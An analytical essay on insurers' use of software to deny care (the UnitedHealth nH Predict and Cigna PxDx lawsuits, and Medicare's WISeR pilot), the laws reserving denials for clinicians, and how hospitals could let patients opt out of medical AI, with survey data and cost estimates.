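If an insurer refuses coverage after treatment, the patient is left with the bill. If it refuses before treatment, she has to pay for it herself or go without, and if it refuses during a stay, she has to pay by the day or leave. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, but a family without savings would have had to take him home.

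### UnitedHealth's predictions of length of stay

Lokken belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for such plans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

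Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates in place of physicians' decisions, and that it knew that about 90% of appeals succeeded and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites internal naviHealth documents reported by the news site STAT. They show that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

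In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies using nH Predict to refuse care. The company says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians decides the case from the patient's own clinical information, without relying on the prediction.

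The company accepts that coordinators use the predictions to plan discharges and to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies. It also says coordinators have not used nH Predict for prior approval since May 2023, which suggests they did before.

Both sides could be partly right. A physician may sign every refusal without seeing a prediction, while the prediction determines when a coordinator starts asking whether the patient should leave. If coordinators also had to meet the 1% target, they had a reason to refer patients to the physician as soon as the predicted days ran out. The physician would still be making the decisions, but the software would have influenced which patients came up for refusal and when.

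In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* explains that state-law claims may survive if they do not interfere with Medicare's standards. The court will therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who makes decisions, not whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. An insurer that had made no such promise would have been much harder to sue.

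The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians. The company must also produce records of its internal AI review board and of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The pay records may be more useful than the code, because they could show whether staff were free to disagree with a prediction.

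The order did not decide whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions. It cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegation, but it does not show whether the new managers or the new software caused it, because both arrived at the same time.

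By August 2026 the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other members. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth was asking to add a late defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not second-guess prices that a regulator has approved. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### Cigna's batch denials

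The dispute over Cigna is about whether doctors looked at the claims they denied. Its PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks claims by comparing the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna's physicians of using it to "deny thousands of claims en masse without meaningful medical review". According to Potter, the complaint puts the pace at about one denial a second. A doctor working at that speed could not have read any of the patients' records.

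Becker's reported in *Cigna sued over new AI-powered claims system* that the first two plaintiffs had sought payment for a vitamin D test and an ultrasound to check for suspected ovarian cancer. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

The judge later ruled that three of the plaintiffs, including the woman refused the ultrasound, could not sue over PxDx. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he accepted Cigna's argument, backed by a sworn statement from a company doctor, that PxDx had not denied their treatment. The ruling shows how little patients can find out for themselves, since the three had guessed wrongly about which process produced their refusals and only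 Cigna had the records to correct them.

Part of the case continues. One more plaintiff withdrew on 12 August 2026, leaving two. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed that month, arguments over whether the two can represent other members would run until March 2027. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

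| | UnitedHealth and nH Predict | Cigna and PxDx |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs allege | Predictions replaced physicians' decisions | Doctors signed refusals in batches without reading the records |
| Company accepts | Coordinators use predictions to plan discharges and schedule reviews | PxDx handles a small subset of services |
| Company denies | That it refuses care because of a prediction | That PxDx is an illegal scheme |
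| Court has ruled | Only the contract claims may proceed | Three plaintiffs cannot sue over PxDx, but a narrower case may proceed |
| Undecided | Whether the tool in effect made coverage decisions | Whether the doctors' review was adequate |

### Rules that reserve refusals for professionals

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In February 2024, Medicare officials told plans that they may use software to help predict a length of stay, but that they may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must first have someone reassess the patient.

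If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, the company broke these rules from 2024 onwards, although much of the alleged conduct is older. The surviving claims in the lawsuit concern only the company's own documents, so the plaintiffs cannot rely on the rules, and enforcement is mainly up to Medicare.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer's physician who confirmed the software's refusal of a chest scan with a click, without considering the patient's record, would break this rule.

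The law leaves out many Californians because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage and shields employers from those rules if they pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large employers do.

Texas, Arizona and Maryland have passed laws that prohibit using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, according to Solum's *AI Prior Authorization in 2026*. Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026) recommended the same standard in a paper for a medical informatics policy summit. If a regulator reads "sole basis" literally, it is weaker than California's wording, because an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature is a second basis. California's duty to consider the patient's record is harder to satisfy by having doctors sign denials in batches, though a regulator still has to check how long the reviews took and which records the doctors opened.

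### Software that may approve but not refuse

These laws let software approve requests on its own but require a professional for refusals. The best reason for the difference is that a doctor has already judged the treatment worthwhile before the insurer receives the request, so at least one clinician has considered the patient even when software approves it. If software could also refuse the request on its own, the insurer would be overruling that clinician without consulting another.

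An insurer that pays for an unnecessary scan can find the error in an audit and may recover the money, but a patient who is wrongly refused a scan has to recognise the mistake and contest it while she is ill. Automatic approval also saves time. An American medical practice spends nearly 13 hours a week on about 39 requests for prior approval, according to AJMC. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, likewise see faster access to care as the potential benefit of these tools and wrongful refusals as the danger.

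The rule fits less well when the treatment can do harm. Doctors paid for each procedure have a reason to recommend more of them, and an unnecessary back operation can injure a patient permanently. The USC Schaeffer Center points out that prior approval can help patients by steering them away from unnecessary treatments. For risky procedures that doctors often overuse, an insurer should have a physician check requests before approving them, and audit a sample of any approvals it leaves to software. It can do both without letting software refuse requests.

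An insurer can follow a rule requiring human review of denials and still let software limit care. If a doctor requests 30 days of rehabilitation and the software approves 14, the insurer can call the result an approval. It can also leave a request pending until the patient gives up. California's law covers both practices because it bars software from delaying or modifying care as well as denying it.

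Even when insurers follow the rule honestly, it can mislead the physicians who review the requests the software does not approve. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 requests are justified. The software approves 800, including 16 that are unjustified, so 98% of its approvals are correct. The 200 requests left for physicians include 116 justified ones. A physician who refused requests because the software had not approved them would be wrong 58% of the time. Insurers should therefore tell reviewers how many of the requests they receive usually turn out to be justified.

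### What appeals reveal about refusals

In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions and denied 3.2 million requests, according to figures that Potter cites. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

About 384,000 refusals (12%) were appealed, and about 307,000 of those appeals succeeded, equal to 9.6% of all refusals. Because nobody reconsidered the other 2.8 million, the 80% success rate on appeal does not show that 80% of all refusals were wrong.

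Let *a* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, *v* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the remaining refusals that would also have been reversed on appeal. The share of all refusals that would not survive an appeal is then

*a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Insurers know what share of denials patients appeal (*a*) and what share of those appeals succeed (*v*), but the total share of denials that would be overturned on appeal depends mostly on the unappealed ones (*u*). If every patient with a good case appealed, *u* would be zero and the total would be 9.6%. If 20% of the patients who did not appeal also had a good case, the total would be about 27%. It would reach 80% only if the patients who did not appeal had cases as strong as those who did.

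The truth is probably between these extremes. Patients are more likely to appeal when their doctor thinks they will win, so *u* is probably lower than *v*. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, do not know that they can, or have nobody to help them.

The "90% error rate" in the UnitedHealth case is even less informative. If 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of them win, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those reversals provide almost no evidence about whether the 9,980 refusals that nobody appealed were correct.

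A reversal also does not prove that the first reviewer was careless. The doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the refusal was reasonable given the original file. This distinction matters for finding the cause, but the patient's care was delayed in both cases.

Regulators could make matters worse by ranking insurers by reversal rates. If an insurer made appealing harder, people with weaker cases would be the first to give up, so its reversal rate might rise while it corrected fewer refusals. An insurer could also lower its rate by rejecting more appeals. Regulators would get a better measure by having independent physicians re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of these refusals that were wrong to within about five percentage points, accurate enough to tell whether an insurer's refusals are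 mostly sound.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior approval. That changed in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 types of service that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

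Under Medicare's WISeR model, a technology company in each participating state uses AI to handle prior authorization requests. According to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025), doctors can treat a patient without requesting authorization first, but the claim will then be reviewed. A human clinician must review every refusal, so WISeR follows the rule that software may approve requests but not refuse them.

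CMS pays each company a share of the spending it averts (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*), which gives the companies a reason to refuse coverage. A company earns nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. But an appeal is possible only if the provider performs the service without approval and then submits a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026), and many providers will not take that financial risk.

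CMS also lowers the pay of companies with poor scores for accuracy and speed, but only by 5–10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency. If a company doubled the spending it averts by refusing more requests, it would still earn at least 80% more, even with the lowest quality score, provided no refusals were appealed. The clinicians who sign the refusals work for companies with this incentive, so requiring their signature is a weak safeguard.

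Companies were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but in the first months one request went unanswered for 83 days. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed the rushed start.

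Innovaccer, the company running the pilot in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Automatic approval was the safer default for patients, but it did nothing to prevent wasteful care, which was the pilot's purpose. Even with automatic approval, doctors in Ohio complained in March that patients in pain were waiting weeks for an answer.

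WISeR has reduced the use of the services it targets. In a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett, spinal steroid injections fell by 7% in the pilot states in the first six months but rose by 14% elsewhere (reported in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*). Other targeted services fell by 22% in the pilot states and 4% elsewhere. Use of the services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so the pilot probably caused the drop.

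The effect faded between the first and second quarters, however, and the study could not determine whether the avoided procedures were wasteful. Some patients may have avoided a useless injection, while others may have given up on one that would have relieved their pain. CMS could find out by having independent physicians review a sample of the refusals. In one of its letters to the companies, CMS questioned Virtix's pattern of refusals and its incomplete decision letters, but CMS's letters do not show what happened to individual patients.

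*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients called the WISeR pilot "horrendous". In early September, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) argued that the pilot delays critical care instead of reducing waste. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data, and the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding. The bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

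## Offering patients a workable way to opt out

The sixty-year-old woman may win the appeal against her insurer, get the more detailed chest scan, and then ask that no software read it. In most American states she has no legal right to insist, and in Europe her right mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. The hospital still has to answer her, so it needs to know whether it can switch the software off for one patient, who would read the scan instead, and how long she would have to wait.

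### The ethical case for refusal

In a 2020 paper, the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm made the best-known case for a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. One of their reasons is that doctors help patients work out what they want. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may have to weigh a small gain in survival against the risk of incontinence, and may want to do so with somebody who understands what incontinence would mean for him. Ploug and Holm also argue that software can be opaque and biased. Doctors have biases too, but colleagues, medical training and the threat of malpractice suits do more to restrain doctors' biases than those of software.

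Their third reason is that patients may act on rational concerns about the future of society, such as a fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Hatherley explains in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024) that such a concern is rational if the patient can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and if the explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people.

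The right to opt out has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, patients may refuse a diagnosis or treatment plan produced by software alone, as when a skin cancer program discharges a patient before any dermatologist has seen the lesion. In the strong version, they may also refuse software that only assists a clinician, such as a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Most medical AI only assists, so the strong version would affect far more care.

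Hatherley rejects the argument from rational concerns because it would justify too much. Many people have had rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers control costs by limiting which doctors and treatments they cover, but patients have no right to be treated outside it. This is a good objection to the argument about society, but it does not affect the other two. On bias, Hatherley replies that clinicians do not have to warn patients about their own prejudices, and that developers also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation. But a patient who feels dismissed by one doctor can often find another, while a biased program may be in use at every hospital nearby.

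Ploug and Holm also want patients to be able to contest a diagnosis they have already received. To do this, a patient needs to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how software and professionals divided the work. A woman whose chest scan came back clear might learn that the software never received her scan from two years earlier, and ask a radiologist to compare the two.

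In a 2023 paper they added a right to a second opinion, which another independent AI system could provide. How much that would help depends on how independent the second system is. If each system misses 5% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of cancers. If the second system misses half of the cancers the first missed, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar images, both will miss 2.5%. A second system also wouldn't help a patient who objects to software making the diagnosis at all.

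The 2023 paper also argues that regulating AI according to its risk is not enough and that patients need rights of their own. When a regulator approves a system as safe, it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients as a group. An individual may weigh them differently, as patients do when they refuse approved drugs. She may also have medical reasons to doubt the system. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal can be a rational response to uncertainty when developers tested a model on few people like her.

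A patient does not have to accept medical software just because it has been approved as safe. But her refusal does not by itself oblige the hospital to provide a person instead, just as refusing an approved drug does not give her a right to a different one. Most objections to opting out are about providing this human alternative.

### Worse care, laboratory methods and cost

Patients who refuse software may get worse care. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading did. If 500 women opted out, radiologists would find about 0.7 fewer cancers among them, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm. This is a reason to tell women the figure, but it doesn't justify overruling them, because competent adults may refuse even treatment that would save their lives. A doctor does not have to honor an opt-out if the only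 alternative falls below an acceptable standard of care, but double reading by radiologists is still an accepted standard.

Another objection is that patients do not usually choose a laboratory's methods. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 developers, pathologists, patient representatives and other experts in the UK. They discussed software that examines cells from the gullet, collected by having the patient swallow a sponge on a string. Pathologists and developers noted that nobody currently tells patients how laboratories process their slides, and asked why AI should be an exception. One participant said that "the NHS is not designed for choice" and that there were more pressing problems.

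The comparison is convincing for software that checks whether a slide is properly stained. It is less convincing for software that decides whether the cells are abnormal, because a pathologist used to make that judgement. Temsah and colleagues, like Rodriguez, compare using AI to having a trainee take part in an operation. The workshop participants also saw a problem with offering no choice, since people who distrust AI might have no other way to get their results.

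Some medical services cannot be provided without software. Modern scanners, for example, use it to turn raw signals into a picture, so a patient who refused all software could not have the scan. A hospital may also use language models for notes, literature searches and risk estimates in the same appointment. A request for "no AI" is therefore too vague to follow, and the clinician has to ask what the patient wants to avoid. If she is worried that an outside company will receive her records, the clinician may only need to type the notes himself.

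One objection to letting patients opt out is that staff who provide a separate service for a few patients have less time for everyone else. One workshop participant argued that humans should not always stay in the loop, because a health system that is over capacity because it lacks AI will not build trust either. This is a serious concern where patients already wait months, but how much it matters depends on how many people opt out and how much work each of them adds.

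Temsah and colleagues propose deciding each request by the interest at stake and whether an alternative is feasible. They distinguish requests to leave technology out from requests for the institution to supply extra staff, time or equipment. A patient has a strong claim to have technology left out, especially when she wants to protect her privacy or keep a person in charge of an important decision. Her claim to extra resources is weaker, and the hospital may weigh it against safety, fairness and cost. In their view, the hospital has no automatic duty to maintain a complete service without AI.

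| Request | Interest at stake | Burden on the hospital | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not send my notes to an outside company's language model | Privacy | The doctor writes the notes | Agree |
| Have a dermatologist check my lesion, because few patients with dark skin took part in the tests | Accuracy for this patient | One specialist review | Agree |
| Have two radiologists read my mammogram without software | Human judgement | About one extra reading | Agree while radiologists are available |
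| Remove all software from my hospital care | General distrust | A separate service, often impossible | Explain the limits and agree on specific uses to avoid |

The responses are judgements based on the proposal, which has no numerical scale. This is a weakness because the hospital decides both how important the patient's interest is and what it can afford, so it could call every alternative infeasible. To prevent this, it should publish in advance which uses patients can refuse, and explain in writing any refusal to accommodate them.

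The proposal also makes opting out depend on the patient's reasons, although people can refuse an operation without giving any. A hospital can respect both principles by asking for reasons only when a request would take substantial resources from other patients. Patients should never have to give a reason for refusing a diagnosis that no clinician has checked.

### What patients want

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points and says 86% of invited panel members took part. The response rate falls to 3% when everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it is counted, so the results depend on Pew's weighting to correct for differences between panel members and other adults.

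Many respondents to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) did not know whether they had anything to opt out of. The survey asked whether, "to the best of your knowledge", any provider had ever used AI in their care; 16% answered yes, 37% answered no, and 46% were not sure. Some of those who answered no were probably mistaken, because much of this software runs in the background. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) quotes a respondent to a small British survey who expected most patients to be unaware of such software.

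Pew also asked people to choose between two statements: 63% chose "I'd like more say" over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% chose "I'm comfortable with how much say I have". In the same survey, 72% considered it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 2026). Among the half of the sample who answered questions about particular tasks, 81% wanted to be told if AI analyzed their scans, 64% if it ordered prescription refills, and 56% if it scheduled appointments.

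Patients can want more say over the use of AI in their care without wanting to refuse it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. But about half or more were open to AI analyzing scans or explaining test results if a person did the final review. The exception was insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI at all and only 5% would let it decide alone.

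Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that over half of American adults in a November Gallup poll were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. That condition probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Pew's results. Both polls suggest that most people want a clinician who can overrule the software, and that fewer want care without the software. Good human review would therefore satisfy many more patients than an opt-out alone, but not the minority who want no AI involved.

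Earlier and smaller studies had similar findings. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held 15 focus groups with 87 American patients just before the pandemic. Participants generally welcomed medical AI but wanted to be able to opt out if they felt strongly, and to dispute or correct its recommendations. None knew of AI having affected their own care, so they were describing what they expected to want.

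Attitudes also change. A survey for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of adults were open to AI in health care, down from 52% in 2024. In the same survey, 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. People may object less to a chatbot they chose than to software a hospital chose for them, although the survey did not test this.

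### From the first notice to the final record

A hospital should tell patients about the software while they can still choose. For breast screening, it should do this in the invitation letter, because a woman who first hears about the software in the examination room may feel it is too late to object. The doctor can mention it when ordering the chest scan.

The notice should describe what the software does. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients need to know where AI is used in their care, what it can influence and what people still control. A breast clinic could write: "Software scores your mammogram and marks areas of concern. One or two radiologists then read it. You can ask for two radiologists to read it without the software." Temsah and colleagues would also tell patients whether their data leave the institution and how uncertain the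 results are.

If a patient objects, the clinician should find out what she objects to and offer the smallest change that meets her concern. Some patients will be satisfied if the radiologist records his own opinion before he sees the software's. Others want no software at all, and some mainly want a person to give them bad news. Participants in the British workshops generally agreed that a person should deliver serious results such as cancer.

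Whoever replaces the software must be able to do the task without it, so for retinal screening the clinic needs an eye doctor or a trained grader. If the patient instead asks for a review after the decision, the reviewer should have the authority to change the original result and should not be someone who approved it.

None of these proposals sets a deadline for the human alternative. A sensible limit is how long the particular patient can wait without harm. The arrangements suggested below are based on that limit.

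| Use | Alternative to offer | Time limit | If no alternative is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a mammogram | Two radiologists without software | The same as for other women | Offer another screening centre |
| Screening a retinal photograph | An eye doctor or trained grader | A few weeks, or sooner if sight has changed | Refer elsewhere and explain the risk of going unscreened |
| Renewing a blood pressure drug | A pharmacist or doctor decides | Before the tablets run out | Arrange an emergency supply where the law allows |
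| Adjusting insulin | A manually controlled pump or injections | Before anyone turns off the automation | Delay the change until the patient has supplies and training |
| Warning of sepsis | Nurses examine the patient at fixed intervals | At once | Explain that the alert has to stay on, or offer a transfer if it is safe |

Temsah and colleagues advise clinicians to record the discussion, the patient's stated reasons, what both sides agreed to leave out, and any limits. The hospital should also record who did the work, how long it took and what they found. Without those details, it cannot tell whether patients who opt out get worse care. The refusal also has to be recorded in the software. If it appears only in the doctor's notes, the scanner will probably send the patient's next scan to the program automatically.

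In an emergency, stopping to ask for consent can cause the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. Yu recommends exceptions that depend on the risk, and warns against assuming that safety always outweighs the patient's wishes. If a radiologist can read a suspected stroke patient's scan as quickly as the software can, the hospital can honour a known refusal. If not, it should use the software and tell the patient afterwards, unless a valid refusal clearly covers this situation.

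An unconscious patient may have refused AI in advance. In many countries doctors must respect a valid advance refusal of a blood transfusion even if the patient may die. A note that reads "no AI" is much harder to apply, because the patient may have meant a chatbot, not an alarm that calls a nurse. Hospitals should ask patients who want such a note to name the uses they refuse. For children and adults who cannot decide, the usual rules on who consents to treatment are a sensible default. Yu notes that a teenager may welcome AI while the parents object, so staff also need to know who settles a disagreement.

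Sometimes a clinic has no human alternative to offer. Yu considers a right to refuse meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Even so, the clinic should tell the patient what she risks by refusing the software, help her look for care elsewhere, and offer whatever human review it can provide later. If she accepts the software because the nearest eye doctor is four hours away, the clinic should record that she had no local alternative, since her agreement is weak evidence that she was content with it.

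### The cost for 10,000 mammograms

Breast screening offers a way to estimate how much work an opt-out would add. If two radiologists read each of 10,000 mammograms, they do 20,000 readings. AI triage that reduces readings by 44%, as in MASAI, would lower the total to 11,200, or an average of 1.12 readings per woman instead of two.

If 5% of the women opt out and two radiologists read their scans without software, these 500 women need 1,000 readings and the other 9,500 need 10,640, for a total of 11,640. The opt-out adds 440 readings, an increase of about 4%, and the programme keeps 95% of the saving. At one minute per reading, the extra work takes a little over seven hours. Notices, separate work lists and staff training could easily cost more than this reading time.

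For any share *q* of women who opt out, the number of readings is

11,200 + 8,800 × *q*.

If 20% opted out, radiologists would do 12,960 readings, still 35% fewer than with double reading for everyone. The formula assumes that the women who opt out are typical. If they were more likely to have high-risk scans, many would have had two readers anyway, and the opt-out would add fewer readings.

An opt-out rate of 5% is only an example, since the polls measured comfort and not how many people would refuse a particular service. The real rate will also depend on the alternative. Many women might wait three extra days to have two radiologists read their scans, but few would wait three months.

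The programme can easily accommodate opt-outs only as long as it keeps enough radiologists. Suppose that after several years of staff reductions it can do only 11,400 readings a year, enough for about 2.3% of women to opt out. If 5% opt out and the programme reads the AI-supported scans first, the remaining 760 readings cover only 380 of the 500 women who opted out. The other 120 have to wait until the next year, when they compete with another 500. The queue grows by 120 women a year even though the number opting out stays the same.

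Further automation would make each refusal more expensive. In a future programme, software might clear 80% of mammograms alone, with one radiologist reading each of the rest. The evidence does not yet support this, but such a programme would need only 2,000 readings for 10,000 women. If 5% opted out for double reading, the total would rise by 45%, to 2,900. The same 500 women would account for more than a third of radiologists' readings, compared with about 9% today. A manager looking for savings would have a strong reason to end the opt-out.

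Radiologists' skill at reading scans unaided may decline along with capacity. If ten radiologists shared the 1,000 unaided readings, each would do 100 a year. At about five cancers per 1,000 women, the 500 scans would contain two or three cancers, too few for the programme to tell whether the radiologists were still good at finding them. Several programmes could send the scans of women who opt out to one centre, so that its radiologists read enough to stay in practice and to measure their accuracy.

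Scans from women who opt out would also give radiologists regular practice in reading without software, a benefit that the cost calculation leaves out. They need this practice for when the software fails. Pathologists in the British workshops had a related worry about how juniors would learn if software handled the straightforward cases, because juniors need experience of whole slides and not only of the areas it flags. When a health service decides how many radiologists to train, it should count unaided reading as part of the screening service, because training more takes years once the capacity has gone.

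### How an opt-out fails in practice

Patients can't use an opt-out they don't know about. A hospital that mentions AI on page nine of its admission papers can still record that every patient received the notice and report that almost nobody refused. To check whether the notice works, the hospital can ask a sample of patients after their visit whether software took part and whether they knew they could refuse. If half are unsure, as nearly half were in the Pew survey, a low refusal rate is weak evidence of what patients want.

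A notice can also protect the hospital more than the patient. Hatherley warns that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid responsibility for unsafe software by saying they had told the patient. A patient who agrees to have software read her scan has not agreed to its use with a type of scanner it handles badly. The consent form should not limit the hospital's liability for such mistakes.

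Delay can make people give up on opting out even when no one refuses their request. If women who accept the software get results in two weeks and those who opt out wait fourteen weeks, most of those with a worrying symptom will accept it. The hospital should compare the two groups' waiting times, including the longest waits, and count the people who withdrew an opt-out after hearing how long they would wait.

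Patients who opt out may also get a worse service. A breast screening programme could save money by giving them one radiologist and no software. In the example, this would take 11,140 readings, 500 fewer than proper double reading and 60 fewer than if nobody had opted out. A fee for human reading would also be unfair, because it might mainly exclude those most likely to want it. In Pew's survey, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI for prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

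Finally, the person who provides the alternative may see only the AI's answer. The woman with the cough asks for a radiologist, and the hospital sends him a report that reads "no abnormality" without the images, or sends the images with the software's marks already on them, which can lead to automation bias. If she has refused the software altogether, he should never receive its output. If she has asked for a second opinion on its result, he should record his own reading first, and the hospital's logs should show that he opened the scan before the report.
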